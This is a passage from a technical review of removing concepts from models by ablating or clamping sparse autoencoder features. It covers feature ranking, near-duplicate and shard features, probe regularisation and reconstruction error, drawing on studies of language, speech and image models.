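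The retain data may correct this. If G also fires on more than 1% of retain tokens, Farrell and colleagues' filter discards it, leaving A, B and C as the top three. But forget and retain sets usually differ in more than the concept. A feature for the style of a scientific abstract would fire often on the research papers in the biology forget set and rarely on Wikipedia, just like a feature for dangerous viruses. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using texts about harmless biology as the retain set.

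Splitting also lowers scores. A single feature that wrote the concept on all 1,000 tokens would score 100. If $n$ shards divide the tokens equally, each scores $100/n$, so with six shards, all of them rank below G. If $n$ near-duplicates fire together and divide the activation equally, each scores $100/n^2$, so three are enough to put them all below G. Ranking by firing frequency handles near-duplicates better, since each still fires on every token. As the dictionary grows, the parts of a concept may therefore fall in the ranking relative to unrelated features that have not split.

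### Activation is not the same as influence

Muhamed and colleagues derive their score from a simplified model of how a feature affects the output. They assume that the output shifts by $z_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is a fixed vector, and that it has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected effect of ablating feature $j$ on dataset $D$, measured as the divergence between the output distributions with and without the feature, is then

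$$\mathrm{Influence}_D(j) = \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_D[z_j^2].$$

The factor $u_j$ cancels in the ratio of forget to retain influence. As Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cancel in comparisons between features, which the final ranking relies on. If the output were twice as sensitive to C's direction as to G's, C would have twice G's influence with half its score. The derivation also leaves out interactions between features, which is a poor approximation for near-duplicates that fire together. Still, the score seems to work better than firing frequency. At equal clamp strengths, ranking by score gave 8% lower accuracy on the hazardous biology questions on average than ranking by frequency, with similar accuracy on unrelated ones.

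The length of a feature's decoder vector also matters if training doesn't fix it at 1. A feature with activation 5 and a decoder vector of length 2 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with activation 10 and length 1, but its squared activation is a quarter as large. Zehavi and colleagues therefore include decoder length in their selection criterion.

A few features may score highly for reasons unrelated to any particular concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied features aligned with the direction in which activations vary most, a direction dominated by a few extremely large values. These features made up between 0.72% and 3.92% of those that ever fire, but they distorted the list of the 50 most important. Excluding them from GPT-2's list reduced the average effect on the model's loss of ablating a listed feature from 0.0966 to 0.0130. That list ranked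 features by general importance. A comparison with retain data would probably remove many of the aligned features, but ablating any that remained would substantially increase the model's loss.

A feature's score depends on the encoder, but the edit acts along the decoder direction, so a feature can score higher on forget data even when the edit changes retain data more. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a feature's encoder and decoder directions are both the unit vector $u$, and the model's activation is $au$ on forget data and $-bu$ on retain data, with $b > a > 0$. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the feature's squared activation is $a^2$ on forget data and zero on retain data. But projecting out $u$ removes $b^2$ from the squared length of the retain activation and only $a^2$ from that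 of the forget activation. Ordinary ablation would not change the retain activation, because the feature is zero there, so the problem mainly concerns edits that suppress the whole direction.

The same work found this mismatch in a real model, using 16 texts from each corpus. For the top 32 features, squared activation was higher on the forget texts than on the retain texts, by about 457 early in generation, 364 in the middle and 342 late. Along the features' decoder directions, the differences were −905, −332 and +946, so at the first two stages the features that looked specific to the forget set lay along directions with more activity on the retain texts.

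Farrell and colleagues also tried ranking features by their estimated support for the correct answer. For each question, they took the score for the correct option minus the average for the incorrect ones, and computed the gradient $g$ of this difference with respect to the activation. The estimate for feature $j$, called its attribution, is $z_j(d_j \cdot g)$. They took the 20 features with the highest attribution for each question, clamped them to −20 to see whether the answer changed, and dropped those that caused too many errors on unrelated questions. In gemma-2b-it, this method produced slightly fewer side effects than ranking by frequency, but it risks fitting the selection to the particular questions. They conclude that the best approach remains unclear.

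### Features that never reach the ranking

The retain filter can discard a feature that carries most of the concept. If A fires on 2% of retain tokens, Farrell and colleagues' rule excludes it, and ablating B and C then leaves the concept on 600 of the 1,000 tokens.

This is especially likely for general features. A feature for viruses would fire on encyclopedia articles about influenza and vaccination, while a feature for one rare pathogen would hardly fire on them. The filter would then keep the general feature and select the specific one for removal. That may suit a developer who wants to preserve the model's knowledge of vaccines, but it wouldn't show that the model has lost the concept of a virus. Khoriaty and colleagues strengthen the effect by using harmless biology as the retain set. They exclude from the candidates for removal any feature whose normalised frequency on that text is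 above a threshold, for example 0.0001, so general biology features are unlikely to be selected.

A feature can also score zero because its contexts are absent from the forget set. If the forget set in the running example contained only the tokens on which A and B fire, their scores would be 67 and 33, and C's would be 0, so the ranking would give no sign that C was related to the concept. Shards are especially easy to miss this way because they fire in separate contexts.

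The scoring data can be narrow. Cywiński and Deja scored features on 20 prompts for each artistic style and 80 for each object, and Li and colleagues used 200 images per concept. Cywiński and Deja's object prompts mentioned no style, but their test prompts asked for each object in various styles. A feature that represents cats only in cartoons might therefore never have fired during scoring. Neither study reports which features fired on the test data but not on the scoring data, so the number missed this way is unknown.

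Muhamed and colleagues found that their method kept accuracy on the biology questions below 40% when it used at least 20% of the data, but not when it used less. This is reassuring about sample size, but a smaller sample of the same corpus presumably covers most of the same contexts, so we can learn little from the result about contexts that the whole corpus lacks.

They also tried selecting features without a forget set, by searching Neuronpedia, a public database of written explanations of features, for "Biology" and taking the 20 most relevant results. This outperformed both the method of Farrell and colleagues and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on forget data. Selection by explanation doesn't depend on the contexts in a corpus, but it can miss a feature whose explanation describes the context in which it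 fires instead of the concept it writes.

### How researchers choose the number of features

The number of features removed is rarely an estimate of how many the concept occupies. Cywiński and Deja report using one feature for each style and $1.9 \pm 0.83$ for each object, but these numbers follow from the percentile settings. In a dictionary of 20,480 features, the 99.999th, 99.995th and 99.99th percentiles leave one, two and three features above the threshold. The published settings use these percentiles for eight, six and six objects respectively, which gives a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The setting for cats, for example, would have selected one feature at each step regardless of how many features cats occupied.

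Cywiński and Deja also observe that most scores are close to zero, and infer that the SAE learned only a few features specific to each concept. But a feature can score low either because it is unrelated to the concept or because it represents a rare part of it, as C does. One of their tests suggests that information about objects extends well beyond the selected features. A classifier using the selected features identified the object with high accuracy at most steps, but one using the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing. Some of that information may concern the object's usual surroundings, so the test doesn't show that the random features produce the object itself.

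For language models, researchers usually choose $k$ by its effect on the model's answers. *SAEBench* tries many combinations of $k$, retain threshold and clamp strength, and reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among those that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%. Muhamed and colleagues use nearly the same criterion. On biology, they chose 20 features for their own method and 5 for Farrell and colleagues' method, and on cybersecurity they chose 30 and 10. These numbers depend on the ranking, the clamp and the permitted side effects, so none of them is a count of the features that hold the knowledge. They also may not carry over to another SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that unlearning was more sensitive to the SAE's training data size, architecture and sparsity than any other evaluation it ran.

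An output score can stop improving before the whole concept is gone. Suppose a model correctly answers all 100 four-option questions on a test. Sixty depend on contexts where A fires, 30 on contexts where B fires, and 10 on contexts where C fires, and removing a feature reduces the model to guessing on the questions that depend on it. Removing A and B leaves $90 \times 0.25 + 10 = 32.5$ correct answers on average. The next feature in the ranking is G, and removing it doesn't lower that number, so a researcher who stops when an extra feature brings no benefit will stop at $k = 2$, with C still in place. If every question depended on A or B instead, removing those two would already bring the model to chance, and even removing C would not change the score. A probe on the edited activations could be a better guide to when to stop.

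A good output score may not require removing the concept's features. In one of Khoriaty and colleagues' methods, the ten selected biology features serve only as a detector. When one of them fires above a threshold, the method clamps a different feature, associated with refusal, to −500 and leaves the biology features' activations at that layer unchanged. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to chance, and the method achieved their best combined score for forgetting and retention.

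### Why a larger k is not enough

In the running example, $k = 4$ would remove all three of the concept's features along with G. In a real dictionary, the researcher doesn't know how far down the ranking the last relevant feature is. Ablating each additional feature tends to remove less of the concept, because its score is lower, but still risks removing something else.

The retain filter doesn't prevent this damage from accumulating, because it limits how often each feature fires on retain data but not how often any of the selected features fires. With a threshold of 1%, ten features could together affect up to 10% of retain tokens, and fifty could affect up to half. Strong clamps make each of these firings more damaging. If a feature fires at 1 on a retain token, ablation moves the activation by a distance of 1, while a clamp to −200 moves it by 201.

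Farrell and colleagues compared clamping 10, 20 and 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, at values from −1 to −100. For a given amount of unlearning, clamping 10 features increased the model's loss on ordinary web text less than clamping 20 or 50 did. None of the three had a clear advantage in accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions, so the evidence that clamping more features does more harm comes only from the loss on web text. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping features lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but increased the loss on web text less.

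Limiting damage to unrelated abilities can leave much of the hazardous knowledge in place. When Muhamed and colleagues required Farrell and colleagues' method to keep 99% of the accuracy on unrelated questions, the model at the best setting still answered 59% of the hazardous biology questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 50% after RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues obtained much stronger forgetting by clamping five features to −300. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell close to chance, but the model also lost about 7% of its above-chance performance on unrelated questions. They used a different SAE and retain set, so the two results are not a direct comparison of clamp strengths.

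Muhamed and colleagues relax the trade-off by deciding for each passage whether to intervene. They measure the fraction of its tokens on which any selected feature fires. If this exceeds the 95th percentile for retain texts, they clamp the selected features on every token, including those where the features did not fire. With 20 features clamped to −500, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 30%, while the model kept 99% of its accuracy on unrelated ones. In the running example, clamping every token would push against the concept's direction even on tokens where C fires, if the selected features fired often enough elsewhere in the passage. If C were the only one of the four features to fire in a passage, the method would leave that passage unchanged.

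## What survives in the features left untouched

In the running example, ablating A and B leaves C writing the concept on 100 tokens. To test whether something similar happens in a real model, a researcher has to look for the concept again after the ablation. She can remove features in order of their scores and check at each step whether a probe still detects the concept, or whether the model still produces it. The number of features she has to remove depends heavily on which check she uses.

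### Erasing a vowel from a speech model

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. HuBERT turns a recording into a sequence of activation vectors, which other systems use for tasks such as speech recognition. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the number of activation dimensions, with about 50 active at a time.

To test erasure, Aparin and colleagues used the vowels from recordings of five people pronouncing the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features of HuBERT's last layer by how well each distinguishes "A" from the other vowels, using the Fisher score, which compares the difference in average activation between classes with the variation within each class. They then removed features from the top of the list and, after each removal, trained a new probe to recognise the vowels from the remaining features. Removing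 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely erased "A". The probe still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were removed, so the removal was selective between those two points.

Aparin and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with no features and adding the highest-ranked ones first. They needed only one or two to recognise a single vowel with high accuracy. This is compatible with the removal result because one good feature is enough to recognise "A", so erasing it means removing every feature, or combination of features, from which a probe could work it out. Using the number of features needed to detect a vowel as an estimate of how many must be removed would give a figure more than 500 times too small.

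They found a similar gap for other properties of speech. The 10 to 150 highest-ranked features carried most of the information about two-way distinctions, such as the speaker's gender. They estimated that complete removal took around 2,000 features in tasks such as recognising accents.

### Why the probe changes the count

The figure of 1,152 comes from an unregularised probe, which was trained with no restriction on the size of its weights. When Aparin and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, the vowels seemed to disappear after they removed only 160 to 400 features.

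An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 recordings, 20 of them of "A". The strongest features are gone, but one remaining feature fires at 0.1 on every "A" and never on another vowel. An unregularised probe can give this feature a very large weight and recognise every "A". A regularised probe with the usual default settings minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \sum_i \ell_i,$$

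where $w$ is the feature's weight and $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss on recording $i$. To recognise the 20 recordings of "A", the probe has to give them a probability above 1/2. Training also makes its average prediction match the true share of 20%, so its probability for the other 80 recordings has to be below 1/8. The feature must therefore raise the log-odds by at least $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. At an activation of 0.1, this takes a weight of 19.5, which adds about 190 to the loss. Ignoring the feature altogether costs only about 50. The probe therefore gives it too little weight to recognise any "A", and the vowel appears to be gone. If the feature fired at 1 instead, the penalty would be about 1.9 and the probe would use it.

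A regularised probe can therefore miss a concept that weakly active features still encode. Aparin and colleagues suspect that this makes their lower counts too optimistic, and they prefer the unregularised probe as the stricter test.

The unregularised probe had more features than training recordings, and in that case a linear probe can usually fit any training labels perfectly. Once it does, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so training has no best solution. Aparin and colleagues report poor convergence and numerical instability. Success on held-out recordings is still evidence that information survives, but they balanced the five speakers across the training and test recordings, so the probe may have relied partly on how these people speak.

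The right probe depends on what will read the activations. Developers train new classifiers on HuBERT's output, so they can also use any information that a new probe can find. The later layers of a language model have fixed weights, and may not respond to a signal that a probe has to magnify to detect. The lower count may be closer to the truth for language models, though an intervention would have to confirm it.

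### Which features held the vowel

The probe in this experiment read only feature activations, so the reconstruction error can't explain why information about the vowel survived. The result is therefore better evidence about untouched features than most ablation experiments provide, although it doesn't show what those features represent.

Aparin and colleagues counted duplicates in each SAE by comparing where features fire, not what they add to the SAE's output. Two features count as duplicates if both fire on more than half of the audio frames where either does. On one set of speech recordings, 219 features in the last HuBERT layer had a duplicate. Even if all 219 concerned "A", they would make up less than a fifth of the 1,152 removed, so duplicates that fire together are not the main reason for the high count. Shards might be, and this measure misses them because they fire in separate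 contexts.

Sub-concept features are another plausible explanation, because an "A" sounds different from speaker to speaker. Many of the removed features may also have little to do with "A" itself. A feature for long sounds, or for a certain pitch, can help a probe if it fires somewhat more often on one vowel than on the others. The experiment shows that "A" survives in some form, but far fewer than 1,152 features may represent it.

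Aparin and colleagues attribute the high count to redundancy and to the way speech sounds are spread over many features. For text, they say tens of features are enough, citing Farrell and colleagues. But Farrell and colleagues judged removal by the model's answers, not by a newly trained probe, so the comparison doesn't show that concepts in text occupy fewer features.

### Probes that stay fixed

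Tests on language models often keep the probe they started with. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, contains two such tests of targeted erasure, alongside the unlearning test described earlier. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains one probe for each of several classes of text, ablates the features that contribute most to one class's probe, and measures the effect on all the probes. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the accuracy that the probe for class $j$ loses when she ablates the features chosen for class $i$. The score is

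$$\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\Delta_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,\Delta_{ij},$$

which is high if each ablation damages its own class and spares the others.

The other test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researcher ablates gender-related features and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions in balanced data. The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs, and Aparin and colleagues' summary of it says that a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction did not always improve results on practical tasks such as unlearning and bias removal.

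A fixed probe and a retrained probe detect different kinds of surviving information. In the running example, suppose a probe learned to detect the concept from the direction that A, B and C share. After A and B are ablated, it still responds on the 100 tokens where C fires, because C writes to the same direction. A fixed probe is therefore good at finding near-duplicates of the ablated features, but it can miss information in other directions that a retrained probe would learn to use, such as a feature for a subject that usually accompanies the concept.

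Running both probes would therefore narrow down what survived. If the fixed probe fails and a retrained one succeeds, the remaining information lies mostly in directions the original probe didn't use, so near-duplicates are an unlikely explanation. If both succeed, something still contributes to the original probe's direction, which could be a near-duplicate, a sub-concept feature that shares part of the direction, or the SAE's reconstruction error. The benchmark's scores alone measure how selectively an ablation acts but don't identify which features carry the remaining information, so they too are evidence only that the concept survived in some form.

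### Styles and objects in generated images

Researchers can check an image generator's output directly for a concept they tried to remove. Cywiński and Deja tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They generated images from prompts naming each target and measured how often a classifier failed to recognise the target. It failed to recognise the style in 96.8% of images after they removed one feature per style. After they removed about two features per object, it failed to recognise the object in 84.2%, so roughly one image in six still contained a recognisable object. Untouched features may account for these images, but the SAE covers only one block of the image model, so the object could also have come through the other blocks.

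In another experiment, Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles, so the dictionary had no chance to learn features for the rest, and then used it to remove all 50. Removal succeeded in 99.8% of images for the styles in the training data and 51.0% for the others. The method ablates the top-ranked feature for a style even if no feature is specific to that style. Removing unfamiliar styles also did more damage to the styles that should have remained, which the classifier recognised in only 67.4% of images, compared with 99.2% for familiar targets. The features removed for unfamiliar styles were evidently not specific to their targets. Where those styles remained recognisable, they must have survived in combinations of more general features, in the error or in other blocks, and the experiment can't separate these.

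Cywiński and Deja also claim that their method is highly robust to adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model generate something it is supposed to have lost. In their main test, which used an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk, the method's accuracy hardly fell, while competing methods did much worse. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that the same attack reduced the method's accuracy from 83.7% to 34.2%.

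The two tests appear to cover different concepts. Kim and colleagues tested objects. Cywiński and Deja don't state which concepts their main test used, but they evaluate objects separately in an appendix, which implies that the main test was on styles. They too report there that accuracy on objects drops significantly, so the claim of robustness holds at most for styles.

It is less clear that the objects came back. Cywiński and Deja argue that the classifier has to name one of the benchmark's objects even when an image contains none of them, so it sometimes names the target by chance. The attack makes up to 40 attempts and counts as successful if the classifier names the target on any of them. If the classifier chose among the 20 objects at random each time, independently of its earlier choices, the chance of at least one success would be

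$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

Successive attempts produce related images, so the true figure is probably lower, but chance could still account for much of the drop.

Cywiński and Deja also used a separate model to measure how well the images matched the target object's name. The average score rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403 after successful attacks. They give no score for images that do contain the object, so it is hard to judge how small this increase is.

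Another attack, Ring-A-Bell, only reduced the accuracy of Cywiński and Deja's method on objects from 82.0% to 79.9%. Kim and colleagues' method, which trains the SAE to keep concepts apart, also lost little under Ring-A-Bell but fell from 94.9% to 49.7% under UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnDiffAtk may be the stronger attack, or how it counts successes may inflate the drop for both methods. In either case, a recovered object shows that the model can still produce it somehow, but not that it does so through near-duplicates or sub-concept features.

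Kim and colleagues tested the features more directly by training probes to recognise objects from the $k$ highest-scoring features for each object. With their own SAE, one or two features per object were enough for good accuracy. With an SAE of the kind Cywiński and Deja use, the probes needed more features and were still less accurate. Some of the information about an object therefore lies outside its top one or two features, but the probes don't show whether the additional features are near-duplicates, parts of the object or things that tend to appear with it.

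### Concepts that no single feature removes

Some concepts seem to be concentrated in fewer features than others. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compared four concepts in SDXL-Turbo, an image model that needs only one to four steps per image. They used publicly available SAEs and a score like Cywiński and Deja's. In their example images, suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but suppressing each of the five most active features for churches, one at a time, never removed the church completely. They also report that Church and Parachute involve more features, and more dispersed ones, than Nudity and the style of Van Gogh.

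The result for churches is expected if the concept is spread over several features, but that could happen in at least two ways. The five features could be near-duplicates that fire together, in which case suppressing one would leave the other four writing the same direction. They could also stand for towers, windows and other parts of a church, in which case suppressing one would leave the other parts. Xiahou and colleagues don't compare the features' decoder directions or firing positions, so their test shows that the concept survives in other features or elsewhere in the model but doesn't distinguish near-duplicates from sub-concepts.

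Their full method selects every feature that scores at least 20% of the top score, multiplies the top feature's activation by a negative factor, and suppresses the others in proportion to their scores. It then fine-tunes one block of the image model to reproduce the edited activations, so the SAE is no longer needed. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier did not detect the concept, before and after this procedure.

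| Concept | Factor for the top feature (SDXL-Turbo) | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL-Turbo, four steps | SDXL, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | −8 | 7.4 → 94.2 | 11.6 → 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Van Gogh | −7 | 57.7 → 95.9 | 7.7 → 62.5 | 93.6 |
| Church | −9 | 1.6 → 84.4 | 0.8 → 70.4 | 64.0 |
| Parachute | −5 | 1.6 → 45.6 | 2.0 → 46.0 | 100.0 |

With one step, the two concentrated concepts were easier to remove than the two dispersed ones. The other columns fit this pattern less well. With four steps, removal worked better for Church than for Van Gogh. In SDXL, the model SDXL-Turbo derives from, run with 30 steps per image, Parachute had the highest score of all.

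Xiahou and colleagues suggest that Parachute was hard to remove from SDXL-Turbo because the SAE doesn't separate it cleanly into sparse features. But they also used the weakest suppression factor for Parachute, and found that stronger suppression generally removed more of a concept. The procedure also reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts less for Parachute (from 29.2% to 21.7%) than for Nudity (from 36.6% to 6.0%).

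Some of the images contained fragments of a parachute after most of it had gone. This would happen if the parachute's parts had separate features and the selection missed some of them. The fragments are the best hint of surviving sub-concepts in any of these experiments, but they could also remain because the fine-tuning reproduced the feature edit imperfectly. In the nudity experiment, the fine-tuned model sometimes left out the whole person, so a high score doesn't prove that the edit removed only nudity.

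### An experiment that would isolate near-duplicates

None of the studies discussed here ablates a concept's top feature and then, separately, that feature's near-duplicates. Such an experiment would need a concept whose instances are known, such as the first letter of a word, and four groups of features:

- **A**, the highest-ranked feature for the concept.
- **N**, its near-duplicates, for instance all features whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 with A's.
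- **P**, other features that add to the activation along a probe's direction for the concept but fall below that threshold, such as features for sub-concepts.
- **R**, unrelated features, matched to N in number, in how often they fire on the concept's tokens and in the size of their contributions.

Let $Y(X)$ be the share of the concept's tokens on which the model still behaves as if the concept were present after the ablation of the features in $X$. The part of the survival that depends on near-duplicates is

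$$Y(A \cup R) - Y(A \cup N).$$

The comparison with R controls for the disruption that ablating more features of any kind may cause. In the running example, ablating A leaves the concept on 40% of its tokens. Also ablating unrelated features keeps this figure at 40%, while also ablating B and C brings it to zero, so near-duplicates account for 40 percentage points. If B were a sub-concept feature with a cosine of 0.5 to A, it would belong to P. Ablating A and N would then leave the concept on B's 300 tokens, and near-duplicates would account for only 10 points. Ablating P as well would show whether sub-concept features explain the rest.

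The ablation should set features to zero, because clamping A to a negative value could also cancel near-duplicates that fire on the same tokens. The reconstruction error should stay in every condition, so that the difference can't come from including it in some conditions and not others.

The positions at which the concept survives would provide a further check. If B is a shard, the concept should remain on tokens where B fires without A, and ablating B should change nothing on tokens where only A fires. A substitution could then distinguish shards from sub-concepts. On a token where B fires, the researcher replaces B's contribution with an equally strong contribution from A:

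$$h' = h + z_B\,(d_A - d_B).$$

If B is a shard, the output should hardly change. If A represents lowercase L and B uppercase L, the model should still name the right letter but may get the case wrong.

Changing only the probe's regularisation reduced the count in *AudioSAE* by a factor of three to seven, so the experiment should use more than one probe. Comparing a fixed probe, probes retrained with several levels of regularisation, and the model's own output would show whether a surviving signal is only detectable or also affects the model's output. Training probes on shuffled labels would show how much of the apparent survival comes from overfitting.

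Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task already provides labels, and Zhang and Wang's determiner features provide a pair that write similar directions and mostly fire separately. Testing that pair would be a good way to find out whether the effect occurs at all. Estimating how common it is would require choosing the concepts before looking for near-duplicates. Many of those concepts might show no effect, because few near-duplicate pairs passed Zhang and Wang's stricter test for sharding.

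## What survives outside the dictionary

Ablating every near-duplicate and sub-concept feature may still not remove the concept. Ablation leaves the reconstruction error $e$ in the activation, and $e$ may contain part of the concept. Later layers may also recompute the concept from information that the ablation didn't remove.

### Splitting a probe's score

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a fixed vector $w$ and reports the concept when the score $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. Since $h$ is a sum, the score is one too. With $S$ for the set of ablated features,

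$$w\cdot h = w\cdot b + \underbrace{\sum_{j\in S} z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)}_{\text{ablated features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\notin S} z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)}_{\text{remaining features}} + \underbrace{w\cdot e}_{\text{error}} .$$

The term $w \cdot b$ is the same on every token, so it can't help detect anything. The remaining features include any near-duplicates and sub-concept features that the selection missed.

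In the running example, suppose the researcher ablates A, B and C, no other feature contributes to the score, and $w \cdot b$ is zero. The scores might then be as follows.

| Tokens | Ablated features | Remaining features | Error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Without it | 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A probe trained before the ablation might have its threshold at 5, in which case it would now miss every concept token. A threshold of 1.25 would find them all, because the concept is still perfectly readable from the reconstruction error alone.

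This case complicates the comparison between fixed and retrained probes. If only the retrained probe succeeds, the surviving signal usually lies in directions the old probe didn't use. In this case, it lies in the old direction but is weaker. Refitting the threshold with $w$ fixed would distinguish the two cases.

The same arithmetic suggests why Farrell and colleagues needed negative clamps. Suppose A, B and C each have $w \cdot d_j = 0.8$ and fire at 10, which gives the 8 in the table. Clamping them to −5 wherever they fire replaces the 8 with −4, which outweighs the error's contribution of 2, so concept tokens score −2. A later layer that responds only to positive scores would no longer detect the concept. But other tokens still score around zero, because the three features don't fire there, so a new probe that looked for scores below −1 would again find every concept token. A clamp of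 −2.5 would bring the score to exactly zero, but only because the error contributes the same amount on every concept token in this example.

### How a concept gets into the error

The L1 penalty can put part of a concept there by itself. Suppose the activation is $td$, where $d$ is the concept's direction with length 1, and one feature writes $d$. The SAE chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(t-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

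$$z = t - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad e = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, d .$$

The feature fires slightly too weakly, an effect called shrinkage, and the reconstruction error contains the difference. Ablating the feature therefore leaves $(\lambda/2)d$ on every token with the concept. For $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this remainder is 5% of the concept's original strength, and other parts of the error could easily obscure it in a real model.

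TopK has no penalty and so avoids this problem, but it sets a concept's feature to zero when $k$ other features are stronger. The concept's whole contribution then goes into $e$, unless one of those other features also writes the concept's direction.

A dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite an example from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A researcher who wanted to remove one of the other boroughs would have no dedicated feature to ablate.

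In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested how much structure the error has. They took 329 publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and ran the models on about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text. They used 150,000 of those tokens to fit the linear map $M$ for which $Mh$ best predicts $e$, and the rest to measure $R^2$, the share of the error's variance that the map predicts.

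The result ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error better, with an $R^2$ between 70% and 95%. If the SAEs had captured everything that lies along fixed directions, a linear map should have been much less successful. Engels and colleagues infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They also found that the map was not mainly undoing shrinkage.

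To see what this means for one concept, write $e = Mh + n$, where $n$ is the part that the map can't predict. The error's contribution to the probe's score is then

$$w\cdot e = (M^{\top}w)\cdot h + w\cdot n .$$

If $M^{\top}w$ equals $0.2w$, for instance, the error contains a copy of the concept's score at a fifth of its strength. If $M^{\top}w$ is zero, the predictable part of the error contributes nothing to the score. $R^2$ averages over all directions, so even a value of 72% doesn't show which case applies to a given concept. $R^2$ is also a fraction of the error's variance, not the activation's. If an SAE leaves 20% of the activation's variance unexplained and half of that is predictable, the predictable part accounts for about 10% of the activation's variance.

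Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they may not eliminate either part of it. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. The predictable part shrank, as expected if it consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend and found that some of the predictable part would remain even at very large sizes. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a concept that occurs on tokens one SAE reconstructs poorly will probably have the same problem in a larger SAE.

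SAEs trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. But Engels and colleagues found that leaving out either part increased the model's loss in proportion to that part's size. They also discuss Gurnee's (2024) finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions harms the model more than random changes of the same length do. In later work, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Leaving out the error therefore seems to do about as much harm as other changes of a kind the model normally encounters.

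The text used to train an SAE also affects how much of a concept is left in its error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. Compared with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, theirs explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance and left less error that could be predicted linearly. A medical concept that is in the error of a general dictionary may therefore have a feature in a specialised one. But these results cover reconstruction as a whole, so they don't show how much of any particular concept moved into the dictionary.

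A small error can contain an entire concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, notes that manipulating features cannot change the error. It uses the relative fidelity, $1 - \lVert \hat h - h\rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, as a bound on what an analysis of features can establish. This bound is loose for a single concept. If $w$ has length 1, the error can contribute up to $\lVert e \rVert$ to the score, which is $0.2\lVert h \rVert$ when the fidelity is 0.8. One concept is usually a small part of an activation, and if its score is $0.1\lVert h\rVert$, all of it could be in the error.

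### The gap between a classifier and the features

One way to look for concepts outside the dictionary is to compare the information a classifier can extract from the original activations with the information in the features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, did this for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, such as chain saws and tench (a fish). They used a vision model, DINOv3, to turn each photograph into 768 numbers, then trained SAEs on those numbers.

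| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the original representation | about 0.998 |
| Best combination of TopK features | 0.897 |
| Best combination of ReLU features | 0.752 |

The gap is large, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the two methods did not get the same amount of supervision. The classifier used the labels to fit a weight for each of the 768 numbers, and it was scored on the images it was trained on. The feature method used the labels only to choose up to 20 features, then counted an image as a tench if all of them fired on it at any strength.

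Requiring all the features to fire is a poor way to combine shards or sub-concepts. In the running example, A fires on 600 of the 1,000 concept tokens. If it fires nowhere else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Requiring B to fire as well leaves no tokens, because A and B never fire on the same token. A classifier that added the activations of A, B and C would have an F1 of 1. A gap like the one on Imagenette can therefore arise even when the features together contain the whole concept and the error contains none of it.

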